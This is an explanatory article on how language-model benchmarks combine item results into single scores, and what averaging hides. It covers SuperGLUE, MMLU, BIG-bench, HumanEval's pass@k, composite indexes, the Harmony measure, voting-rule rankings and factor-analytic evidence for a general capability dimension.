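# Why single benchmark scores hide where language models fail, and what structured evaluations show instead

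## How a benchmark turns many answers into one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with rules for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, cover school subjects, law, medicine, programming, office work and many other areas. Developers quote the results when they release a model. Customers and regulators read them too, and usually see one number per benchmark.

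An item is one question or problem in a benchmark, with a rule for scoring the answer. The most common rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A suite is a benchmark made up of several smaller tests, usually called "tasks" or "subjects". An aggregate score is one number, usually a mean, computed from a model's results on all of these tests.

Such a score records how many test items a certain model answered correctly when given certain prompts. People infer a capability from it, such as understanding English or writing software. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how this inference became common with GLUE and SuperGLUE, two suites of English-language tasks. Their creators presented them as evaluations of general-purpose language understanding, and the field came to treat the scores as a general marker of progress. The inference can fail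 even for a simple skill. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, correctly completed the school rule for the order of arithmetic operations when given its opening. Given (1 + 1) × 2, however, it continued with 3 instead of 4. A test item that asked only for the wording of the rule would have given the model full marks without showing whether it could apply the rule.

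### SuperGLUE

By mid-2019 the best system on GLUE scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) therefore assembled eight harder tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but the systems of the day could not. In BoolQ, for example, the system answers a yes/no question about a short passage, and in WSC it decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun.

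The benchmark first averages the metrics within each task that has two, then averages the eight task scores. In MultiRC, for example, each question comes with several candidate answers, any number of which may be true. One metric scores each answer separately, while the other gives credit for a question only if the system judges all its answers correctly. BERT, the main baseline model, got 70.0 on the lenient metric and 24.0 on the strict one, for a task score of 47.0. Its eight task scores were 77.4, 79.7, 70.6, 47.0, 71.7, 71.6, 69.5 and 64.3, which average to 69.0. The estimated human score was 89.8.

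Each task counts equally because Wang and colleagues had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. But WSC has 146 test items, while ReCoRD, a test of reading news articles, has about 10,000, so one WSC item affects the total as much as about 68 ReCoRD items.

The suite also includes a diagnostic set of sentence pairs, which experts labelled with the linguistic phenomenon each pair involves, such as double negation. Teams had to submit predictions for this set, but the results did not count toward the average. BERT scored 23 on it and humans scored 77, on a correlation scale where 100 is perfect. That gap is far wider than the gap between their average scores.

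### MMLU, and two ways to take a mean

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, and many are practice questions for real exams. The test set has 14,079 questions, at least 100 per subject, each with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the evaluators count the most likely letter as its answer. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, but its accuracy ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry.

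Hendrycks and colleagues computed accuracy over all the questions together. This item-weighted mean (also called a micro average) gives more weight to subjects with more questions. A subject-weighted mean (a macro average) takes the accuracy within each subject and then averages those accuracies with equal weight.

Giving equal weight to each subject instead of each question can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 900 law questions and 100 chemistry questions. Model A gets 50% of the law questions and 90% of the chemistry questions right, while model B gets 60% of both. If each question counts equally, A scores (450 + 90) / 1,000 = 54% and ranks below B, which scores 60%. If each subject counts equally, A scores (50 + 90) / 2 = 70% and ranks above B, which still scores 60%.

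The effect is smaller on MMLU itself, where averaging GPT-3's results over the four broad disciplines gives 44.2% instead of 43.9%. For the Llama 3.1 models before their final training, Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* reports the item-weighted means, and the model card on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reports the subject-weighted means.

| Model (parameters) | Item-weighted | Subject-weighted |
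|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion) | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (70 billion) | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion) | 85.4 | 85.2 |

Subject weighting raises the smallest model's score by 1.1 points and lowers the largest model's by 0.2, which means that the smallest model is relatively weak in the subjects with the most questions. The gap between their scores shrinks from 19.8 points to 18.5, although no answer has changed.

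Other choices affect the score more. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reran the test under one set of conditions and got results that differed from the developers' published scores by up to 5.0 points. Claude 2.1 scored 73.5 instead of 78.5, and GPT-4 scored 82.4 instead of 86.4. Earlier versions of the same group's evaluation had used only 5 of the 57 subjects.

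### BIG-bench

About 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed to BIG-bench, which has 204 tasks on topics including linguistics, physics, social bias and film recommendation. Raw scores from such varied tasks do not average well. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, used 62 of the multiple-choice tasks, whose questions have from 2 to 34 options. Blind guessing scores 50% with two options and about 3% with 34.

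BIG-bench therefore rescales each task before averaging. The formula, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives it, is

(raw − low) / (high − low),

usually multiplied by 100. In the account of *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), 0 stands for random guessing and 100 for human experts. Take 100% accuracy as the high mark. A model that gets 60% right on a two-option task then scores (60 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 20. The same 60% on a 34-option task becomes 59. A model that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

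According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), the total is the mean of the rescaled task scores, and the best models in 2022 scored below 20. The effect of rescaling depends on the comparison. The Gopher team used a simpler correction, subtracting only the chance level, and found that the broad pattern of its results did not change.

A smaller suite, BIG-Bench Hard, keeps 23 of BIG-Bench's tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that its makers picked tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a later and harder suite, changes the averaging rule. To penalise uneven models, it uses a form of the harmonic mean, which weak results pull down sharply. For example, a model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary mean of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

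### HumanEval and pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 Python problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because their model's training data already contained solutions to published problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which are small programs that check the code's output on chosen inputs. The evaluators run the model's code against these tests and give no credit if it fails any of them.

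A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so it may fail a problem and then solve it. The pass@k metric is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, the evaluators draw a larger number of samples, n, and count how many are correct, c. For one problem,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs, 21 of which consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 0.53. It is tempting to take the observed success rate of 0.3 and compute 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It amounts to putting each sample back before drawing the next, so one failure can fill both places in a pair, and over many repetitions the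 estimate comes out too low.

The benchmark score is the mean of these values over the 164 problems. Codex, the model in the paper, solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Three problems that the paper prints in full make the difference easier to see. Codex's chance of solving them in a single attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, a mean of 0.36. With a hundred attempts the first two become near certainties and the third rises to about 0.39, which lifts the mean to 0.80. (The paper also reports that Codex had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations.)

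### Where these suites stand now

Models have largely outgrown all four. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2020 that models had essentially reached human level on SuperGLUE about a year after its release. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that MMLU was the dominant general benchmark through 2023, then stopped being useful for comparing the leading models as they consistently passed 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the published results of GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it adds that a developer may omit a benchmark because of cost or positioning.

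In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when its top models score close to its observed ceiling and the differences between them are too small to tell from noise. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means that the top five scores are close together relative to that error. They applied the index to 60 benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated.

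The count of 29 is much less reliable than the ranking of the benchmarks, because it depends heavily on how the index treats test size. The index replaces the number of items in each test with its square root, so that huge test sets do not dominate. For a test as large as MMLU on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the index would be about 0.75, or "high" saturation. With the true number of items, it would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using the true number of items, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

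The paper gives HumanEval as its first example of a saturated benchmark. It leaves BIG-bench out of the 60 benchmarks because up-to-date results were lacking, and it counts BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated.

### The composite indexes of 2026

As single test suites became less useful, evaluators turned to composite scores, whose component tests they can replace. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, publishes the widely quoted Intelligence Index. In September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science that had replaced MMLU as a harder standard, because models had saturated it. Version 5 of the index, released on 27 October, is a weighted mean of nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25% of the score.

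| Category | Evaluation | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (office software workflows) | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 70 | 15% |
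| | CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 10% |

Most of the nine results are percentages, but for AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis has judges compare pairs of submissions and calculates an Elo rating, as in chess. The firm converts the rating to the common scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so the top model's 1,812 becomes 65.6 out of 100. Items also carry different weights, as they do in SuperGLUE. One CritPt question is worth a quarter of a point on the index, while one HLE-Diamond question is worth a hundredth of a point.

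At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. Artificial Analysis noted that no model led on all nine evaluations, and six models came first on at least one. The total also depends on how long a model may work and on the version of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download) trailed the leader by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5. Sebastian Raschka, who lists the scores in a gallery of model designs, therefore warns against comparing numbers across versions.

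Raschka also prints the four category scores beside the total. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 in total, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Different weights would give a different total. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for single professions, weighted by how often each capability appears in that field's work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another composite, replaces fixed weights with a statistical model.

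### Flat scores

Most of these totals are weighted sums of item results, in which an item's weight depends only on its task or subject. A flat score treats items as interchangeable and unconnected. Items are interchangeable if every right answer within a task counts equally, however hard the item is. They are unconnected if the credit for one never depends on the result of another, even when both need the same skill. BIG-Bench Extra Hard combines task scores with a harmonic mean, so each task's effect on the total depends on the other tasks' scores, but each task score is still based on a plain count of right answers.

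A single score may hide a capability boundary, which is the point, in difficulty or in a structure of skills, beyond which a model's success rate falls sharply. It may also hide dependencies between skills. For example, long division requires subtraction, but a count of right answers doesn't show whether a model that failed the division items could subtract.

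## What averaging discards

The case against flat scores rests on four premises:

1. The items in a benchmark need different skills.
2. Models differ in which of those skills they have.
3. Many different patterns of results give the same mean.
4. The decisions that people base on a score depend on the pattern.

If all four premises are true, people who see only the mean will sometimes choose the wrong model or fix the wrong fault. But any of them could be false, and then the mean may be all a user needs.

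### Three models that score 70

Consider a test of four skills, A to D, with 25 items for each. Each skill requires the one before it, as multiplication requires addition, powers require multiplication, and compound interest requires powers. Three models each answer 70 of the 100 items correctly.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Y | 18 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 70 |
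| Z | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 70 |

Suppose a bank wants a model for a new task that needs skill D. X got none of the 25 D items right. A model with a true success rate of 11% would miss all 25 about one time in twenty, so X may have some ability, but too little to be useful to the bank. On these results, Y should succeed about 68% of the time and Z nearly always.

The three models also need different repairs. X has a capability boundary between C and D, and training it on D could add up to 25 points to its score. The same training could add at most 8 points to Y's score, because Y misses about three items in ten on every skill. Y's developers should look for a cause that affects all four skills, such as misread questions or badly formatted answers.

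Z's results contradict the assumed order of the skills, since a model that cannot add should not be able to work out compound interest. Perhaps the answer key for the A items is wrong, Z has memorised the D items, or skill D does not depend on skill A. Z's developers should check the items before retraining. If Z did memorise the D items, it may fail the bank's task too.

### Items need different skills

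*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 items in ten languages. A language model labelled each item by subject, the kind of skill required (knowledge, reasoning or values) and whether it concerns a particular culture. In checks, 87% of the subject labels and 97% of the skill labels were correct.

The labels show that a benchmark covers a mixture of subjects, which often differs from what its name suggests. Of the English items, 65.1% fall outside their benchmark's stated subjects. For example, ToolBench, which tests the use of software tools, includes questions about the past rosters of basketball teams. Benchmarks with the same purpose also differ in content. More than half of MMLU's questions concern the humanities and social sciences, whereas 76.1% of the questions in KMMLU, its Korean counterpart, concern science, technology,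 engineering and mathematics. A model that scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU may therefore be weak in science rather than Korean.

However, these labels describe only an item's subject, and two items on different subjects may still need the same ability. The premise would be false if, for example, the same ability decided whether a model could answer a question about basketball and a question about chemistry. Checking this requires answers from many models, because the labels don't show which abilities an item needs.

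### Models differ in their strengths

BenchHub tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 of its English items. In 29.5% of the 105 possible pairs of models, one model did better in science and the other in "art and sports".

They also looked at pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 percentage points of each other. The median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. When they compared the two models in each pair subject by subject and averaged the differences, ignoring which model was ahead, the median was 4.70 points and the largest was 8.46. If the items were spread evenly over the six broad subjects, chance would explain only about one point of this, so the differences are real but modest. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* describes models with similar totals as sometimes having "entirely disjoint strengths and weaknesses", which is too strong for gaps of this size,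 and none of these pairs looks like X and Z.

A single score would not hide where a model fails if all models acquired skills in the same order. In the example, every model would master A before B, B before C and C before D, so a total of 70 would always mean scores of 25, 25, 20 and 0. Real models come closer to this than the example suggests, because their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together.

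### Many patterns give one mean

In the example, 5,316 different combinations of four results add up to 70, so a reader can't tell from the total which combination produced it. Only totals of 0 and 100 can each be produced by just one combination.

Using a different kind of average does not remove the problem. The harmonic mean, for example, separates these three models, giving Y 70%, Z 62% and X zero. But a model with scores of 0, 20, 25 and 25 also gets zero, even though it does well on everything except A.

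Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Cartography* that models can have the same total score but different latent abilities if the answers depend on more than one such ability. Nobody observes these abilities directly; statisticians infer them from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

The proof uses two items that depend on different abilities and two models with opposite strengths. For example, the first model might have a 90% chance of answering item 1 correctly and a 50% chance on item 2, while the second has 50% and 90%. Both have an expected total of 1.4 right answers, so the abilities can't be recovered from it. In statistical terms, the total is not a sufficient statistic, which would keep everything the data can reveal about the abilities. The proposition shows only that such pairs can exist, not how often they occur among real models, and it does not apply if a single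 ability explains all the answers.

Reporting one score per benchmark does not fully solve this either. Hardy and colleagues analysed over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that used six benchmarks. They compared six statistical structures and preferred one in which every item depends on a general ability shared by all the benchmarks and an ability specific to its own benchmark. Because this structure has seven abilities but there are only six scores, a model with more general ability and less of each specific ability can get the same six scores as another model.

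Ranking the models by the estimated general factor instead of the leaderboard's average gave a similar order overall (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one of the about 40 models in the top 1% stayed there. The top places, which attract the most attention, therefore depend on how the score is computed. Both rankings use a single number, so this comparison is not evidence that a profile would do better.

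### Decisions depend on the pattern

The differences between X, Y and Z do not matter to some users. If a customer's questions are split equally among A, B, C and D, and every error is equally serious, each model will answer about 70% of the questions correctly and the customer has no reason to prefer one. The mean is the right number for anyone whose work has the same mixture as the benchmark.

Few users are in that position. BenchHub compares model rankings on test sets tailored to five imagined applications with rankings on a general test set balanced by subject. The list of the five best models changed in every case. For an English legal chatbot, the set combined legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers, and the top model changed from Qwen3-Next-80B to the smaller Qwen3-30B. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two stayed the same, but Mistral Small rose to third place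 and Qwen3-30B dropped out of the top five. The comparison does not show whether using the tailored lists would lead to better chatbots.

A developer improving a model needs the pattern even more than a buyer does. From the total of 70 alone, the developer can't tell that X needs training on D, that Y has a general fault, or that someone should check Z's test items.

### How tasks and weights move a ranking

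A benchmark's designers decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a model's results as a list of values, one for each task or criterion, and the aggregate as a weighted sum whose weights the user chooses. In the paper's example, three choices of weights give three different rankings.

| Model | Equal weights | A counts double | D counts double |
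|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70.0 | 76.0 | 56.0 |
| Y | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Z | 70.0 | 64.0 | 76.0 |

The choice of weights can affect the ranking here because each model is ahead of the others on at least one task. A model that beats another on every task ranks above it under any weights.

Leaving a task out of an average gives it a weight of zero. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) tested how this affects rankings on SuperGLUE by re-ranking about 55 models on different selections of its eight tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different lists of the top three. Many of the models were variants of one design, the Transformer, so some of the changes in ranking may come from differences too small to matter.

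BenchHub ran a similar test with newer models. It repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 items in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the proportions of two benchmarks, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. A model's average accuracy varied by 3.4 points between these mixtures in English and by 5.0 points in Korean. When it compared each model's ranks under each pair of mixtures, 53.3% of the English comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. However, with 100 draws per mixture, even a small shift in rank can be significant, and the broad order of the models stayed the same.

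### Harmony, a measure of evenness

One remedy is to publish the mean with a second number that shows how far to trust it. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a number called Harmony, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when a model performs about equally well on all parts of a benchmark and no part dominates.

The calculation starts with a division of the benchmark into k groups of items. Let aᵢ be the model's accuracy in group i, wᵢ the group's share of all items and μ the overall accuracy. Each group gets a closeness value,

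Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²),

which is 1 if the group's accuracy equals the overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The bandwidth b sets how fast it falls. To find b, take the median of the group accuracies, then the median distance of the groups from it, and multiply by 1.4826. If the result is below 0.02, use 0.02. The closeness values, weighted by group size, are then scaled to add up to 1:

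pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ.

Harmony is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k.

If all the shares are equal, H is 1. If one group has nearly the whole share, H is close to 0.

For Y, every group lies 2 points from the mean, so the shares are equal and H is 1. For X, the median accuracy is 90% and the median distance from it is 10 points, which makes b about 0.148. Only skill C, at 80%, is near the overall accuracy of 70%, so it gets 95% of the total share and H is 0.17. This low value indicates that X's overall accuracy describes few of its skills.

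Z, however, gets 0.93 even though its accuracies run from 40% to 100%, because b grows with the spread of the accuracies. A model with accuracies of 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% would also get 0.93, although its gaps are half as wide as Z's. Harmony is therefore good at detecting groups that lie far from the mean relative to the typical spread, but a model with uneven performance can still get a high value. Harmony also doesn't identify the weak group, since X would get the same 0.17 if it failed A instead of D.

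Most benchmarks are not divided by skill, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues group the items automatically. They treat two items as similar if the model assigns similar probabilities to possible next words while it processes the correct answers. A clustering method then sorts the items into between 2 and 20 groups, which can differ from model to model. To check the method, they built test sets in which one subject made up between 30% and 70% of the items. Harmony estimated from the automatic groups correlated strongly with Harmony computed from the true subjects.

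They then calculated Harmony for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, and took its average and variance across the models for each benchmark. A high average with a low variance means that the total score reflects broad competence for nearly every model. The benchmarks varied widely. In ARC-Easy, a test of school science, questions on biological concepts outweigh those on geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science, so a model good at biology can outscore one with broader knowledge.

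To test whether low Harmony distorts scores, the researchers removed items that were too similar to others. They cut between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, and more where Harmony was lower. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed by a statistically significant amount on those with low Harmony, so the original scores on the latter had depended on the surplus of similar items.

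Larger models did not consistently perform more evenly. Harmony fell with size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose with size in Gemma and OLMo. During the training of two OLMo 2 models, harmony dipped at first and then rose steadily, while average accuracy barely improved and so did not reflect most of that change.

### Benchmarks as elections

Another remedy is to replace the mean with a better ranking rule. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare a benchmark to an election, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. Cardinal benchmarks combine the numerical scores, as a mean does, while ordinal benchmarks use only the order of the models on each task.

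In the example, each skill counts as one ballot. On A and B, X ranks first, Y second and Z third. On C, X and Z tie for first, with Y last. On D, Z ranks first, Y second and X third. The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, and tied models split the points for their places equally. X gets 5.5 points, Z gets 3.5 and Y gets 3.

Removing X leaves Y and Z level, since Y beats Z on A and B, and Z beats Y on C and D. Including X had put Z ahead of Y, although X has no bearing on which of the two is better.

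Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every ordinal rule must have some defect of this kind. With at least three models and two tasks, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- It produces a consistent order, without cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
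- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

The Borda count breaks the last condition. A mean of scores satisfies it, since adding a new model leaves the other models' means unchanged. But a mean needs scores that are comparable across tasks. If one task's designers switch to a metric with a wider range, that task gains influence over the mean.

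Arrow's theorem shows that a defect is possible, but not how often it occurs. Zhang and Hardt measured this on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They compared each benchmark's diversity, the extent to which its tasks rank the models differently, with its sensitivity to changes that should not matter. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for such tests, gives adding weak models as an example. The more diverse a benchmark was, the more sensitive its ranking. Designers who add varied tasks to cover more skills therefore also make the overall ranking less stable.

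Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that real benchmarks do not produce every possible combination of rankings. They apply the theory to metrics instead of tasks, counting accuracy, running time and output length as one vote each, so one model beats another if it does better on more metrics. On MMLU's formal logic questions, this rule produces a cycle: GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

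The researchers show that cycles cannot occur if the rankings have one of three structures:

- **Single-peaked:** the models can stand in a line such that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the farther they stand from it on either side. The number of metrics must be odd.
- **Group-separable:** in any set of three or more models there is a group that each metric ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest. Again the number of metrics must be odd.
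- **Near-consensus:** any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU's 57 subjects. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one structure held for every subject. But four of the six metrics were variants of accuracy. With accuracy metrics alone, the rankings were single-peaked throughout in 99.0% of cases. When time or length was included, the figure fell to 33.1%. The structures that avoid Arrow's impossibility result therefore hold most reliably when the metrics already agree, which fits the trade-off that Zhang and Hardt found. However, majority voting can produce a consistent order without these structures. With one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, it still did so for 80.8% of the individual rankings.

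The choice of rule for combining scores can change the rankings. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues recalculated the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards with several voting rules in *Vote'n'Rank* (2022). Three of the five rules they compared on SuperGLUE produced a different winner from the mean. On GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. They also asked whether a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another. A mean always allows this, while some voting rules limit it.

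The rule also determines how easily a developer can cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to add to a model's training data to rank it first, in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* For a mean over m tasks, it is the smallest number of tasks whose possible gains add up to at least m times the gap between the model's score and the leader's. If a rival of X, Y and Z averages 80%, each of them trails by 10 points across four skills and needs to gain 4 × 10 = 40 percentage points in total. X can gain 100 from D alone. Y can gain at most 32 from any one skill, so its developer would have to train on two.

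For the median model on MMLU, training on 16 of the 57 subjects was enough under a mean score. Under the mean win rate, which averages the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, the number rose to 44.5. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 13 and 22 of 24 tasks. The calculation assumes that training on a task raises its score to 100% and doesn't lower other scores, so real cheating would usually require more tasks. But the win rate changes with the set of models compared. Partly for that reason, a new version of HELM, a large evaluation suite, used mean scores instead in 2025.

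Even a voting rule that is stable and hard to rig produces only a ranking. By majority vote, X beats Y on three skills to one and beats Z on two to one, with one tie. X therefore comes first, although it answered none of the D items correctly. The ballots would be the same if it had answered 16 of them correctly, because it would still rank last on D.

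## Whether one number summarises a model well enough

Real models are more alike than X, Y and Z. If a model that beat another at law always beat it at chemistry and programming too, a single total would rank models correctly for every purpose. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain the pattern. Researchers who apply the psychologists' methods to language models usually find that one dimension explains far more of the variation in scores than the rest.

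### Components and factors

The methods start from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Analysts rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a table of twelve benchmarks has a total variance of 12. In principal component analysis, they then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with squared weights that add up to 1. This sum is the first component, and its share is its variance divided by the total. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

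When all pairs of k benchmarks have the same positive correlation r, the first component weights every benchmark equally, and its share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For twelve benchmarks this comes to 8% if the scores are unrelated, 54% if they correlate at 0.5 and 100% if they correlate perfectly.

Factor analysis splits each score into a part that depends on a few factors shared by several benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, which includes measurement error. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores are related to that factor, and a general factor has sizeable loadings on all the benchmarks. Some studies report a factor's share of the total variance, while others report its share of the common variance. The common variance excludes the benchmark-specific parts, so the factor's share of it is higher.

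Even a table of random numbers has a first component that is larger than its second. Researchers using parallel analysis therefore generate many random tables of the same size and keep a real component only if it is larger than 95% of its random counterparts.

### The evidence for one dimension

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The main sample was the 96 model configurations (a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Its variance was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 obtained from random tables, while the second component's variance of 0.91 was below its threshold of 1.57. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, including GDPval, a set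 of professional tasks. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) reported a similar result for 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. But these scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two studies are not independent.

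Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores from technical reports and other evaluations. Only 19 models had results on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with a typical 40–60% in tests of people. The sample is small, and Krakauer calls the statistical conclusions provisional, but the direction agrees with the larger studies.

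### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the idea of one dimension into a working measure. It gives each model a single value, even when two models have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

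an S-shaped curve similar to those of item response theory. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-5 at 2.65 and that of GPT-4o at 1.77. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-5 should therefore score 88% and GPT-4o 33%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Each model had scores on at least four benchmarks. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for large values. Adding the same amount to all capabilities and difficulties would leave every prediction unchanged, and so would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes in proportion. To fix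 the scale, they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Because some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, the fit can place both on the same scale.

The public version, which uses a different scale, now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to its publisher, the research group Epoch AI. The group also converts an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark.

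For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula accounted for 81% of the variance on average. Ho and colleagues also compared the index with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. In the same test, the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This is good evidence that the index captures something beyond the quirks of its component benchmarks, but some of the agreement must come from newer models doing better on nearly everything.

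Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and the largest errors in their predictions follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

### Whether subject labels mark separate abilities

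If the main dimension explains nearly everything, dividing a benchmark by subject should reveal little. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, whose expert-level questions are labelled with eight subjects. It used 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions without images. Each question is represented as a point with 29 coordinates, one per model, equal to 1 if that model answered correctly and 0 if not. Questions that the same models solve lie close together, so if chemistry were a separate ability, the chemistry questions should form a cluster.

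The researchers reduced the coordinates to three principal components and found that the subject labels accounted for 3.5% of the variance in them. They then simulated models whose answers all depended on a single ability. The labels accounted for 3.1% of the variance on average in these simulations, and for more than 4.2% in one simulation out of twenty, so the real figure is within the range that a single ability would produce.

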